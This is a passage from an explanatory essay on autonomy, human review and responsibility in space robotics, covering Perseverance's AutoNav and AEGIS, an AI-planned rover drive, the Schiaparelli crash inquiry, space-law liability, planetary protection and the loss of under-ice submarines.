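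At the start of each planning shift, an analyst studied the latest data and gave a "Go" or "No-Go" for driving. The analyst checked whether a fault had stopped the last drive, whether all the wheels were on the ground, and whether any hazards were nearby. The only "No-Go" of the campaign came after a software bug reset the rover's computer during a drive.

The rover planners then drew the next drive on a screen, and their software turned the drawing into commands. If they had fresh pictures, they used a three-dimensional model of the ground to choose the exact path for the first stretch, up to 30 metres. Beyond that they only set waypoints, up to about 120 metres apart, and left the rover to find a path between them. They also marked *keep-out zones* around places the rover must not enter. Other programs checked the commands before the team sent them.

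The rover could therefore stop or choose its path between waypoints, but it could not choose its destination or enter a keep-out zone. These constraints, set in advance, had to hold while nobody could intervene, like the limits on a weapon without a communications link.

The team worked five days a week, so a Friday plan typically covered three sols. On some weekdays, data from Mars arrived too late for the shift on Earth, so the team developed a way to plan without knowing where the rover was. They sent the previous commands again with more waypoints at the end, and the rover used a number stored on board to determine which part of the route to resume. On sol 408, they extended the drive planned for sol 407 without having seen any data from it. On sol 409, they had data from sol 407 but not from sol 408.

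The rover covered 699.9 metres over those three sols. As of February 2026, this was still the longest distance a planetary rover had driven without human review. People worked on all three days and approved each extension, but the information they reviewed was always at least one drive out of date.

### How AutoNav finds a path

Perseverance's autonomous navigation system, AutoNav, works roughly as follows:

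1. Two cameras on the rover's mast photograph the ground from slightly different positions, about once for every metre driven.
2. A computer measures how far each feature shifts between the two pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones, which allows the computer to calculate distances and build a map of heights.
3. The software compares possible paths across this map. It looks up to 15 metres ahead and evaluates the ground under each wheel, according to Mars Daily. It excludes paths that enter a keep-out zone.
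4. The rover follows the best safe path towards the next waypoint while the computer works on the stretch after it. Earlier rovers had to pause for about two minutes at each step.
5. By comparing successive pictures, the computer measures how far the rover has really moved, since its wheels can slip.
6. If the software finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for people.

AutoNav detects hazards by their shape, such as large rocks and steep slopes. According to NASA, it does not detect hazards such as sand by itself, so rover planners have to mark them as keep-out zones. Avoiding these zones depends on the rover's estimate of its position, which gets worse as it drives. AutoNav therefore keeps further away from each zone as the error grows.

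A simple model shows what happens at a narrow passage. Suppose the passage between two zones is *w* metres wide, the rover needs *b* metres, and its position error grows by *r* metres for every metre driven. After *d* metres, the rover can be sure of staying out of both zones only if

*w − 2rd > b*

If the passage is 20 metres wide, the rover is 3 metres wide and its position error is 2% of the distance driven (all invented values), then after 425 metres of driving the error is too large for the rover to enter the passage.

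Perseverance met a situation like this on sol 385, the third day of a weekend plan. After about 470 metres of driving, it reached a corridor between two craters that the rover planners had marked as zones to avoid. It could not find a path that was certain to avoid both, so it stopped, having driven only 14 metres that sol. The stop put nothing at risk, and the planners had expected it. New pictures would allow them to correct the rover's estimated position and send it on between the craters. It drove 245 metres on the next sol.

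A newer program lets the rover correct its own estimate of where it is. The program compares a panorama from the rover's cameras with satellite images, takes about two minutes, and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* says that people can now command the rover to drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home". Sunlight, temperature and communication still limit how far it can drive in a sol.

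The rover's growing position error used to force a human check at least once every few sols. The people correcting the position looked at fresh pictures, so they could also notice other problems, such as a patch of sand. Now that the rover rarely needs people to correct its position, the mission team has to decide how often to have them check for other reasons.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

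Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that the rover used AutoNav to evaluate 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year (nearly two Earth years). The Opportunity rover set the previous record of 2.4 kilometres over 14 years. AutoNav may not have chosen the path for all of the 88%, because "evaluate" is broader than "steer". During the 31-sol journey to the delta, however, the rover drove 94.8% of the distance in AutoNav mode.

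By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other rover on another world, and had used AutoNav for about 90% of that distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. The share for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, was about 5%. Perseverance made the longest drive in a single sol, 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, an average of 94 metres an hour.

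These figures show that AutoNav works on the ground where people chose to use it, but not how it would perform on terrain that the rover planners avoided, such as the sand ripples on the direct route to the delta.

### Choosing rocks for the laser

Faster driving makes it harder for scientists to choose targets. A rock they see in the distance on one sol may be "right in front—or even behind us—on the next", as a member of the mission warns in *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023). After a long drive, the rover is also in a place nobody has seen. Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light from the spark to find out what the rock contains. The laser hits a very small spot, so scientists normally need a picture before they can aim it. Until they have one, the instrument sits idle or fires at whatever lies in a fixed direction.

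AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses a target while the scientists wait. It takes a picture and searches for closed outlines, which are likely to be rocks or patches of exposed bedrock. It measures features of each one, such as size, shape and brightness, and ranks the candidates by the features the scientists specified beforehand. It then aims the laser at the best match and fires. AEGIS can also correct the aim at a target that people have chosen, such as a thin mineral vein that the laser could miss because of a tiny pointing error.

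Curiosity's team has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and Perseverance has it too. In 2017 Raymond Francis and colleagues reported on AEGIS's first period of regular use on Curiosity, during which the rover drove 2.5 kilometres into unexplored terrain. AEGIS selected the kind of material that the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time. Without intelligent aiming, they would have expected about 24%.

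The 24% is an estimate of what undirected aiming would have achieved, because the rover did not alternate between the two methods in a trial. Some of the people who reported the result also developed AEGIS. But the difference is so large that a moderate error in the estimate would not change the conclusion. The more important limitation is that a success only means AEGIS found the kind of rock the scientists had asked for. They might have preferred another rock in the same picture if they had seen it.

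### Waypoints from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. JPL's engineers used Claude, a language model from Anthropic that can also analyse images, to choose the waypoints, which had been part of the rover planners' job. The rover still used AutoNav to steer around obstacles.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe most of how the drive was planned. Engineers gave Claude information from years of rover driving, satellite images and slope data. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a route from ten-metre segments. It criticised and revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in the special language that rover planners use.

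The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted position along the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. One stretch passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. The ripples were clearer in pictures from the ground than in the satellite images, and the engineers divided the route more finely there. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

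JPL says the model used the same imagery that human planners rely on, but Anthropic reports that the model had not seen the ground-level images. If Anthropic is right, JPL's claim that the AI created a safe route without the input of human route planners is also too strong, because the engineers used those images to correct the route. Anthropic also reports that the engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. Both organisations had an interest in the demonstration's success, and two drives are too few to tell whether the model plans better or worse than people.

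The engineers could review these routes in time because the rover stayed parked until the commands arrived. They could take as long as they needed and change or reject a route, but not once the rover had set off. Mars was about 362 million kilometres away, so a signal took 20 minutes each way. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, and at its average speed the rover covered about 66 metres in the 40 minutes a message would have needed to reach Earth and return.

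A route from a language model therefore doesn't create a responsibility gap as long as the engineers really judge it before sending it. They knew what the model proposed and could have prevented the drive. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they also had information that did not come from the machine they were checking. If a later version of the model analyses the ground pictures too, it will probably make fewer mistakes, but the engineers will have less independent evidence for finding the rest. It would then matter whether the halved planning time came from drawing routes faster or from checking them less.

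### A wheel in the wrong place

Perseverance could drive onto smooth ground that turns out to be loose sand, and a wheel could sink so deep that the rover cannot get out. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never escaped.

AutoNav by itself meets the tracking condition quite well for rocks but not for sand. Together, the rover and its planners can respond to sand if the planners recognise it in an image and mark it. If the planners overlooked a visible ripple, they failed to do their part. If the sand lay under a firm-looking crust, neither they nor the rover could have responded to it before the wheel touched it.

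Even then, the rover has some protection, because it can measure how much its wheels are slipping, and people set limits on how much slip and tilt to tolerate. They can also relax those limits. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team allowed more slip and tilt for the climb up the rim of Jezero Crater between September 2024 and December 2025. If the rover had got stuck on the way up, the outcome would have traced back first to whoever approved the new limits. They might have had a good reason, since they wanted to reach ground that the old limits ruled out.

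Tracing is easier here than for Matthias's planetary vehicle, which changed its own behaviour by learning on Mars. Perseverance also drives better than when it landed, but mainly because engineers on Earth wrote new software for it. They can compare versions and find out who approved each one.

The evidence from Mars is less complete. A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of pictures, too much to send to Earth every day. The rover keeps them in a store that holds 540 images, and each long drive overwrites older ones unless the team has moved them. Normally the team retrieves every fifth pair and the last five pairs. In certain fault cases, the rover saves the last few pairs before the fault and gives them high priority for transmission. So if a wheel sinks and the drive stops, investigators will probably see the ground that caused it. But if a sharp rock dents a wheel midway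 through an otherwise normal drive, and the team finds the dent a week later, the picture of that rock may no longer exist.

### A rock that nobody examined

One way an observation can be wasted is if AEGIS responds to the scientists' description of a target but not to the reason behind it, much as the wolf classifier responded to snow. For example, scientists hoping to find a certain mineral might ask for pale rocks, and AEGIS might fire at a patch of pale dust. The scientists could have foreseen this *kind* of mistake, and they accepted it when they decided to use AEGIS.

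In the other case, the rover drives past an unusual rock that nobody on Earth has noticed yet. AutoNav treats rocks as obstacles and cannot respond to their scientific value, so the rover doesn't stop as a geologist on foot would. The scientists may find the rock in the pictures a day later and have to choose between sending the rover back and giving up the observation.

A missed observation probably harms no one. The rock is still there, and no one is worse off than before. Researchers who would have used the data miss a benefit, but they had no right to a measurement of that particular rock. A wasted laser shot uses some time and power, but if the instrument would otherwise have been idle, the scientists have usually lost very little compared with not having AEGIS.

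However, some losses are more serious, because the rover's working life is limited and a passing dust storm can't be observed later. The mission's leaders are answerable to the public for how they use the rover, since taxpayers fund the mission so that scientists can learn about Mars. Taxpayers can reasonably ask why it missed an important discovery, but a missed rock doesn't wrong anyone. Contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth would be different, because it could spoil the evidence for every later mission. Planetary protection rules exist to prevent this.

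The journey to the delta shows how people can take responsibility for missed observations in advance. The science leaders agreed to limit observations for a month so that the rover would reach the delta quickly. The team assessed each science request by how much driving time it would take up over the whole campaign, and allowed only one diversion, for the rover to examine the ground with radar. If the rover passed an interesting rock that month, it was because identifiable people had set a priority and could defend it, even though AutoNav chose the path past the rock.

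Perseverance has collected 29 samples of rock and loose surface material for a later mission to bring to Earth, but according to Universe Today, nobody has firmly committed to that mission, largely because of its cost. If the samples stay on Mars, that may be Perseverance's largest scientific loss, and it would have nothing to do with autonomy. The governments and agencies that decided not to fetch the samples would be responsible.

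### The people who supervise space robots

Few researchers have studied how people who work with such machines think about controlling them. In November 2023, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different aerospace companies for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. Each interview lasted between half an hour and an hour. Most of the participants had a background in engineering and now managed projects or companies, and one had operated spacecraft. One of the researchers read the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes. Their shorter 2024 paper, *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, uses the same five interviews, so it doesn't provide separate evidence.

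All five valued human decisions, though they expected robots to become more autonomous. They wanted people to set high-level goals and help when something unexpected happened. One described a mission with a delay of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, so the spacecraft has to do everything by itself.

Some of them trusted the machine more than its operator. One feared that operators would end up "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and use up the fuel. Another said that, to increase trust in the system, their company let people abort an operation, although aborting at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. This is a problem for the view that meaningful human control always requires a way to intervene, because a person who aborts based on old information may cause the accident she is trying to prevent.

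The study shows that companies may add human control for reasons other than safety. One participant's team had given astronauts a task during a long flight mainly to make them feel involved. But the study measured opinions instead of performance, and five interviews, mostly with managers, cannot show what rover planners in general believe.

In *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, Jetter, Raule and colleagues propose that operators should be able to switch between steering a robot directly and giving it general tasks. Curiosity's operators already have a version of this choice. They can specify how far each wheel turns, order the rover to drive along an arc, or give it a goal and let it find the path. In the proposal, the robot could also ask for help and suggest how closely people should control it, though on Mars a request for help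 would have to wait for the next contact. Jetter and colleagues have not yet tested the idea with users.

Moving the reviewers closer to the rovers is another way to make review timely. In *Low-Latency Teleoperations*, Lupisella, Wright and Bleacher consider astronauts who orbit Mars and operate rovers on the surface almost in real time. From Phobos, a moon about 6,000 kilometres above the surface, a signal would take about a fiftieth of a second each way. An astronaut who saw a robot about to drop or hit something could stop the robot.

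Lupisella and colleagues still expect the rovers to do much of the driving themselves, because the crew would have other work. The crew would lose contact whenever the planet blocked the signal, so they would have to finish critical operations beforehand or leave the equipment in a safe state. NASA would also have to send people on a dangerous journey to supervise rovers that currently put nobody at risk.

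## The Schiaparelli crash: what an inquiry can trace and who answers in space law

A rover on Mars can usually stop and wait for people on Earth, but a lander falling through the atmosphere cannot. On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its lander Schiaparelli because the onboard computer calculated that the craft was underground when it was still 3.7 kilometres up. Schiaparelli was meant to test a landing before ExoMars, ESA's joint programme with the Russian space agency Roscosmos, sent a rover.

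Schiaparelli's descent should have taken about six minutes, but a radio signal needed almost ten minutes to reach Earth that day. The lander entered the atmosphere at 14.42 UTC. Nobody on Earth could know this until about 14.52, more than four minutes after it crashed.

### A negative altitude

ESA's inspector general chaired the inquiry. His report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), reconstructs the descent from data that Schiaparelli sent to its mother ship. The times below come from that report, and the first two heights come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*.

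| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14.42.07 | Schiaparelli enters the atmosphere |
| 14.45.23 | The parachute deploys at about 12 km, and just over a second later the motion sensor reaches its limit |
| 14.46.03 | The front heat shield drops away at about 7.8 km |
| 14.46.19 | The radar switches on |
| 14.46.46 | The computer starts using the radar, although a consistency check has failed |
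| 14.46.49 | The computer releases the parachute |
| 14.46.51 | The thrusters start |
| 14.46.54 | The thrusters stop at about 3.7 km |
| 14.47.28 | The lander hits the ground at about 540 km/h |

According to The Planetary Society's *ExoMars*, Schiaparelli was supposed to keep its parachute until it was 1.2 kilometres above the surface. Its thrusters would then have lowered it to about two metres, and it would have dropped the rest of the way.

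The trouble started when the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the lander swinging. The motion sensor could measure rotation only up to a certain rate. Beyond that rate it was "saturated" and raised a warning flag. As long as the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning at the maximum rate in one direction, although it was really swinging back and forth. Roughly,

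*error in orientation = assumed rate of rotation × time the flag stays up*

The engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds. At 165 degrees a second, a rate chosen for illustration, that would cause an error of about 2.5 degrees, and a full second would cause an error of 165 degrees. Schiaparelli's actual error was about 165 degrees, so its computer calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

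The swinging soon died away, but the error remained. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its own line of sight, and the computer corrected this for the angle at which it believed the lander was tilted:

*altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)*

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct reading of 4 kilometres became an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

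The computer detected a conflict between the radar and the motion sensor. The designers had assumed that any such conflict would come from a faulty radar, but because Schiaparelli could not land without the radar, they had programmed the computer to use it anyway after five seconds. The radar was working correctly. Nobody had programmed the computer to check the orientation or reject a negative altitude.

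The computer then released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below the release height. It had to run the thrusters until the lander's energy fell below a set level. For each kilogram, that energy is roughly

*gravity × altitude + ½ × speed²*

Martian gravity is 3.7 metres per second squared, so at an altitude of −3.6 kilometres the first term is about −13,000 joules. A speed of 100 metres a second adds only 5,000. The computer therefore stopped the thrusters at the first opportunity, after 3 seconds instead of 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the computer also activated the equipment for use on the ground while the lander was still falling.

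### Four root causes

The inquiry found no broken part. It identified four root causes:

- The engineers' model of the parachute predicted much gentler swinging than the lander experienced.
- The saturation flag stayed up too long, and the navigation software handled saturation badly.
- The engineers did too little analysis of faults and worst cases, so the lander could not recover from an error.
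- The project managed its subcontractors poorly and accepted the sensor without recording how long the flag stayed up.

Tolker-Nielsen calls the long-lasting flag the fundamental cause. If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have discovered the other problems. A safe landing would have been poor evidence that the design was sound, just like the wolf classifier's perfect record.

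The engineers could have anticipated the violent swinging. Their model left out the pulsing of a parachute's open area at supersonic speeds, an effect NASA knew about from wind tunnel tests and its own flights. When NASA's specialists simulated Schiaparelli's parachute after the crash, the lander's rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in many of the runs. The project's own simulations before the flight had also shown that the lander might rotate at more than 150 degrees a second, but nobody examined what would happen near that rate. The test bench could not feed motion into the sensor, so it could not reveal the mistake either.

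Budget and schedule problems contributed to the crash. The project was constantly short of money, and partway through it replaced duplicate electronics with a single set. Launch windows to Mars open only every 26 months, and the pressure to meet the 2016 window encouraged shortcuts in how the lander would handle faults.

### Where the trail ends

The tracing condition is hard to apply to Schiaparelli because different people held different parts of the necessary knowledge. The sensor's supplier was best placed to know how long the flag lasted, but the prime contractor did not specify this clearly and wrote its own mathematical model of the sensor. The navigation designers did not treat saturation as a danger because the parachute model predicted it would not happen. The programmers implemented the navigation method they received, including a sign error that made no difference.

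The public report names none of these people, but two of their decisions deserve criticism. Somebody accepted a sensor without measuring a property on which the landing depended, and somebody approved software that would act on an impossible altitude. Whoever made these decisions may not deserve much blame if they were working to a deadline and had good reason to trust a colleague's prediction.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Organisations try to prevent bad outcomes by having several people check the work. But extra checks help much less if they share the same mistake, as with the sensors on Wood's tank hunter, and Schiaparelli's checks largely depended on the same prediction about the parachute.

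An engineer responsible for one part could hardly have noticed this. System engineering was supposed to catch it, and the prime contractor had to do that work while ESA oversaw it. Both organisations meet List's conditions for being responsible quite well, since they could get the relevant information, judge the risk and change the design. Responsibility therefore extends beyond the individual mistakes to these two organisations, which failed to connect what their members and partners knew.

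Collective responsibility of this kind can become an excuse if "the organisation" accepts the criticism and nobody in it has to do anything differently. The inquiry tried to avoid this by recommending new roles. One person or office would control the acceptance of equipment. A joint team of Russian and Italian engineers would be responsible for the whole system on the next ExoMars mission, so investigators would know whom to question if that mission also failed.

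The board's membership is a reason for some caution. ESA calls the inquiry independent and external, but five of its eleven members, including the chairman, were current or retired ESA staff. However, a senior NASA engineer and several professors also took part, and the findings are unflattering to ESA.

The British lander Beagle 2, which disappeared in 2003, sent no data during its descent, so investigators had less to work with. Times Higher Education's *Lessons learnt from Beagle 2 and plans to implement recommendations* reports that the inquiry singled out no technical failure or individual's act that could alone explain the loss. The inquiry criticised the practice of treating a lander as just another instrument on its mother ship. Schiaparelli transmitted until six seconds before impact, but it sent only part of its data. The crash destroyed the rest, which was stored in the lander's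 memory for transmission after landing.

### Supervising a craft that nobody can reach

No other country had a legal claim over Schiaparelli, since ESA had destroyed only its own property. But Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* quotes the treaty's further requirement that private activities have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". For an international organisation such as ESA, the treaty makes both the organisation and its participating states responsible.

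Continuing supervision cannot mean that an official must always be able to intervene, because that would bar private companies from landing on Mars. Von der Dunk (2025) points out that people still conduct most space activities remotely, and that the law treats technology mainly as a means for humans to act. On this view, the state supervises the people who run the mission. It can inspect the design, attach conditions to the licence, require reports during the flight and demand the data afterwards. When the descent lasts six minutes, all of this supervision happens before or after it.

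Martin and Freeland argue that the duty to supervise still applies when a private mission uses artificial intelligence. *Artificial intelligence space liability and regulation* is more doubtful, arguing that reduced human control fits poorly with continuing supervision. This worry is most convincing for a machine that keeps learning after launch, because the state would have licensed one pattern of behaviour and might get another. It is less convincing for a lander like Schiaparelli, whose software followed rules people had fixed in advance.

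The treaty also leaves open which state is the "appropriate" one. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) describes a hypothetical satellite that one state operates with software from a company in a second state, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. Its working group could not agree on which state would be responsible. One member thought the software developer's state could be, since it may be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Other members favoured the state that deploys and operates the craft. *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* (Wedenig and Nelson, 2024) also examines whether the developer's state could be responsible.

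For a craft beyond reach, the operator's state seems the better one to hold responsible, because it can forbid the launch. It may not be able to inspect foreign software on its own, but it can refuse a licence until the developer hands over the test results. This matters because the decisive fact in the Schiaparelli crash was a detail of one supplier's sensor.

### Liability on Earth and in space

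*Whose Fault Is It?* (2020) explains that space law separates responsibility, which arises from an unlawful act, from liability, which can follow from a lawful activity that causes damage. The 1972 Liability Convention places liability on the *launching state*, which is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One object can therefore have several launching states. A Russian rocket carried Schiaparelli from Kazakhstan on ESA's behalf, so a victim would have had a choice of defendants.

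A launching state keeps that status even if it sells the craft in orbit. The International Institute of Space Law's working group would prefer liability to pass to the new operator, who controls the satellite and can manage its risks. That makes sense for a satellite that takes commands. When nobody can intervene, the launch may be the last time anyone has full control, which is a good reason to base liability on the launch.

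The convention has two standards of liability. If a space object causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is *absolutely* liable, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone did anything wrong. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. If the damage happens anywhere else, such as in orbit or on Mars, the claimant must prove *fault*.

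In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) explains why launching states are absolutely liable for damage on Earth: spaceflight was very dangerous, and these states took all the benefits and controlled both the mission and the information about any accident. Li thinks these reasons are weakening as software makes more of the decisions and information becomes easier to get. Li proposes that a state be absolutely liable for an AI-controlled craft only if it had not properly certified the AI. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove fault. Li would keep the present rule until certification standards are accepted.

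But most of the reasons still seem to apply. A farmer whose barn is hit by a falling satellite had no say in the launch, and her loss is the same whether a person or a program chose the satellite's path. The launching state may have no control during the fall, but it had control when it allowed the launch of a craft that nobody could stop. Information can also be hard to get. ESA published a shortened version of the Schiaparelli report because only the parties to a technical agreement could receive the full one, which a foreign claimant might never have seen.

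### How to show fault for an autonomous decision

If Schiaparelli had crashed into another country's rover, that country would have had to prove fault, but the convention does not define fault. Li explains that the drafters left this open because they expected few accidents in space and did not want to delay the treaty.

The claimant would have to show that people were careless before the launch, since it would make no sense to accuse the computer of carelessness. The inquiry's findings would help. The flight data show which calculation went wrong, and NASA's experience shows that a competent team could have expected the swinging. A check for negative altitudes would have taken little effort. The investigators also believed that the lander could still have come down safely after the sensor error, for example by using the radar to work out its orientation. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*,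 the craft might have survived with "other checks and balances".

ESA could have answered that it was using accepted simulation methods and that nobody had foreseen this chain of events. Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit*, a law firm's commentary, describes a stronger defence for operators of machines that learn, who could argue that they took all due care and that the machine's behaviour was unforeseeable. This would be a weak defence for Schiaparelli, because its software did not learn and the project's own simulations had shown signs of the danger. If a machine does learn, a court could ask whether it was reasonable to let it keep learning where nobody could check it.

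Lawyers disagree about how much space law needs to change. Some members of the International Institute of Space Law's working group would treat an AI failure like any other software fault, while others think AI's unpredictability may require new legal instruments. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, sees a legal gap behind a 2021 near miss between Starlink and OneWeb satellites. Both operators' automated systems had detected the danger, so if the satellites had collided, the dispute might have been about how the two systems should have coordinated.

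Li proposes to classify systems by how far people can override them and to set stricter safety standards where they can override less. This approach would suit landers well, and the Schiaparelli inquiry's recommendations could serve as a first draft of the standard for them. The recommendations include testing key properties of each part, analysing the worst case as well as the likely ones, and rejecting any altitude that is negative or changes by kilometres in a second. A claimant could then compare the design with the standard without explaining everything the machine did.

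Even a successful claim would only make one state pay another. Like the UN draft on autonomous weapons, the space treaties do not hold the machine responsible, but they lack the draft's demand for individual accountability. Whoever approved Schiaparelli's software would answer to an employer, if to anyone.

### Keeping Mars clean

A lander that crashes on an empty plain wrongs nobody, but a Mars mission can wrong others by bringing microbes from Earth. If the microbes spread, later scientists might be unable to tell whether a trace of life was Martian, and any native life could be harmed. Both harms would be irreversible, so contamination is the main moral reason for limiting what an exploring machine does on Mars.

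Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but it sets no standard for how clean a spacecraft must be. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets limits in a policy that the major agencies follow, though it is not legally binding. Under its long-standing limits, a Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry at most 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores on its surfaces, and on average no more than 300 per square metre. A lander that will enter a *Special Region*, where microbes from Earth could probably multiply or Martian life is especially likely to exist, may carry only about 30 spores in total. COSPAR defines these regions mainly by temperature, which must be above roughly −25°C, and by the availability of water.

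Engineers must meet these limits before launch. They assemble the craft in clean rooms, wipe its surfaces with alcohol, bake the parts that can stand the heat, and count the spores that survive. Mission planners choose a landing site without accessible ice. They also consider crashes, because a hot radioactive power source could melt buried ice and create a temporary habitat for microbes.

Cleaning a spacecraft prevents contamination without relying on its computer to detect it. Schiaparelli's computer miscalculated the lander's position by several kilometres, but the cleaning still worked. This protection is limited because a crash can break parts open and release microbes from inside them.

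The cleaning also depends on people following the procedure. Before NASA launched Curiosity in 2011, engineers opened a sterile box and fitted a drill bit to the rover. NASA's planetary protection officer learned of this late, and the agency moved the mission to a less strict category, which ruled out sites with ice. In 2019 the private Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years when dried. An American foundation had put them on board, and its founder later said he had not told the lander's operators. COSPAR's rules for the Moon are much looser than those for Mars, but the case shows that a state cannot supervise cargo it does not know about.

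A rover may also come across a sensitive site that nobody expected. Perseverance's navigation software cannot tell whether salty water appears under a slope in summer, so the rover may drive onto the slope unless people have marked it as a keep-out zone. Curiosity's team considered a similar problem in 2016, after satellite images had revealed dark streaks near the planned route that might have been caused by water. The rover was not clean enough to touch the streaks, but the team knew about them before it arrived and so had time to look into photographing them from a distance. Later research suggested that such streaks are probably flows of dry sand.

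If the first sign of a Special Region is a damp patch in front of the wheels, people may have no time to review it. On a long drive, the rover could cross the patch and carry soil away hours before anyone saw a picture. Engineers could program a rover to stop when the ground looks unlike anything in its earlier images, and planners could order shorter drives where the satellite images are unclear. There would be many false alarms, but each would delay the rover by only a sol or two, while contamination could be permanent. Once stopped, the rover should not drill or move its wheels until people have examined the pictures. A lander that comes down in a Special Region by mistake cannot wait for people to review the site before it touches the ground.

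## Robot submarines under ice: accepting the risk before the dive

Oceanographers who send a robot submarine under an Antarctic ice shelf usually hear nothing from it until it returns. A British team lost one in 2005 and never found out exactly why. Before sending its successor under the ice, the team had the person in charge of it state the highest chance of loss he would accept.

### Silence at fifty kilometres

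An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, typically about 180 metres thick where it meets the open sea. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) can follow a programmed route far into the water beneath the shelf, without a cable or a pilot.

Salt water conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves, so the signals that ordinary radios and satellite navigation use fade out within a metre or two. Sound travels much farther, but acoustic modems typically work over only a few kilometres and carry little data, and echoes from the ice and the seabed can garble the message. These limits matter much more than delay. Sound would take about 33 seconds to carry a message through 50 kilometres of water, if it could carry one that far. A radio signal from Mars takes minutes, yet engineers can receive a picture from a rover there and not from a submarine 50 kilometres from their ship.

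*Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the British team learned from a range and a bearing on a laptop that its vehicle had survived the last dive of its campaign under Pine Island Glacier. The first dive had taken about 18 hours, and nobody could have reviewed the vehicle's actions under the ice until the dive ended.

In open water, an AUV in trouble can rise to the surface and radio its position. Under an ice shelf, it would rise until it hit the ice and stay there. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, put the chance of recovering a stranded vehicle at "almost zero". A second robot might reach a vehicle stranded within a few hundred metres of the shelf's edge. Farther in, a team could drill down with hot water, but this would be very expensive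 and the team would need to know where to drill.

### The loss of Autosub2

On 16 February 2005, Autosub2, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) from the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, disappeared on its second dive under the Fimbul Ice Shelf. It was about 15 kilometres from the edge, beneath 250 metres of ice, according to *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). Only one other AUV had attempted such a dive, and its operators had lost it on the first try.

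Fazackerley (2005), in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face*, reported that Autosub2, a £1.5 million robot, had tried to float to the surface and had been trapped. The official inquiry (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*) attributed the loss to a technical failure, but without the vehicle the board could only estimate which one, and it thought a loss of power and an abort command equally likely.

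If an abort command caused the loss of Autosub2, the vehicle was lost because of its own fallback behaviour, which was to surface. Surfacing is a sensible response to a fault in open water, where a ship can collect the vehicle. A later vehicle, Autosub3, once aborted a mission and surfaced because of a network failure that engineers traced to badly made cable joints. The more pessimistic experts whom Brito and colleagues consulted estimated that the same fault would have an 84% chance of destroying the vehicle under an ice shelf.

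The board also estimated the likelihood that the fatal fault came from manufacture or assembly (52%), maintenance (25%), design (14%) or mistakes in operating the vehicle (7%). It had no wreck to examine, so these percentages are judgements. They suggest that the decisive mistake was probably made in a workshop, long before the launch.

Nobody can trace the loss to a particular joint or technician, but the board could still criticise the organisation. The engineers had worked soundly, yet they had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or risk, which Strutt calls "a major management weakness". Such a procedure might not have caught the fault, but it would have shown what the managers knew about the danger and whether they had decided to accept it.

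### How the owner's limit works

The centre responded with a procedure for deciding whether an AUV should go:

1. The *responsible owner* states the highest probability of losing the vehicle that he will accept.
2. The lead scientist lists the missions, with their distances and surroundings.
3. Engineers estimate the probability of loss for the whole set.
4. If the estimate is within the limit, the missions go ahead. Otherwise the team has to reduce the risk or drop some of them.

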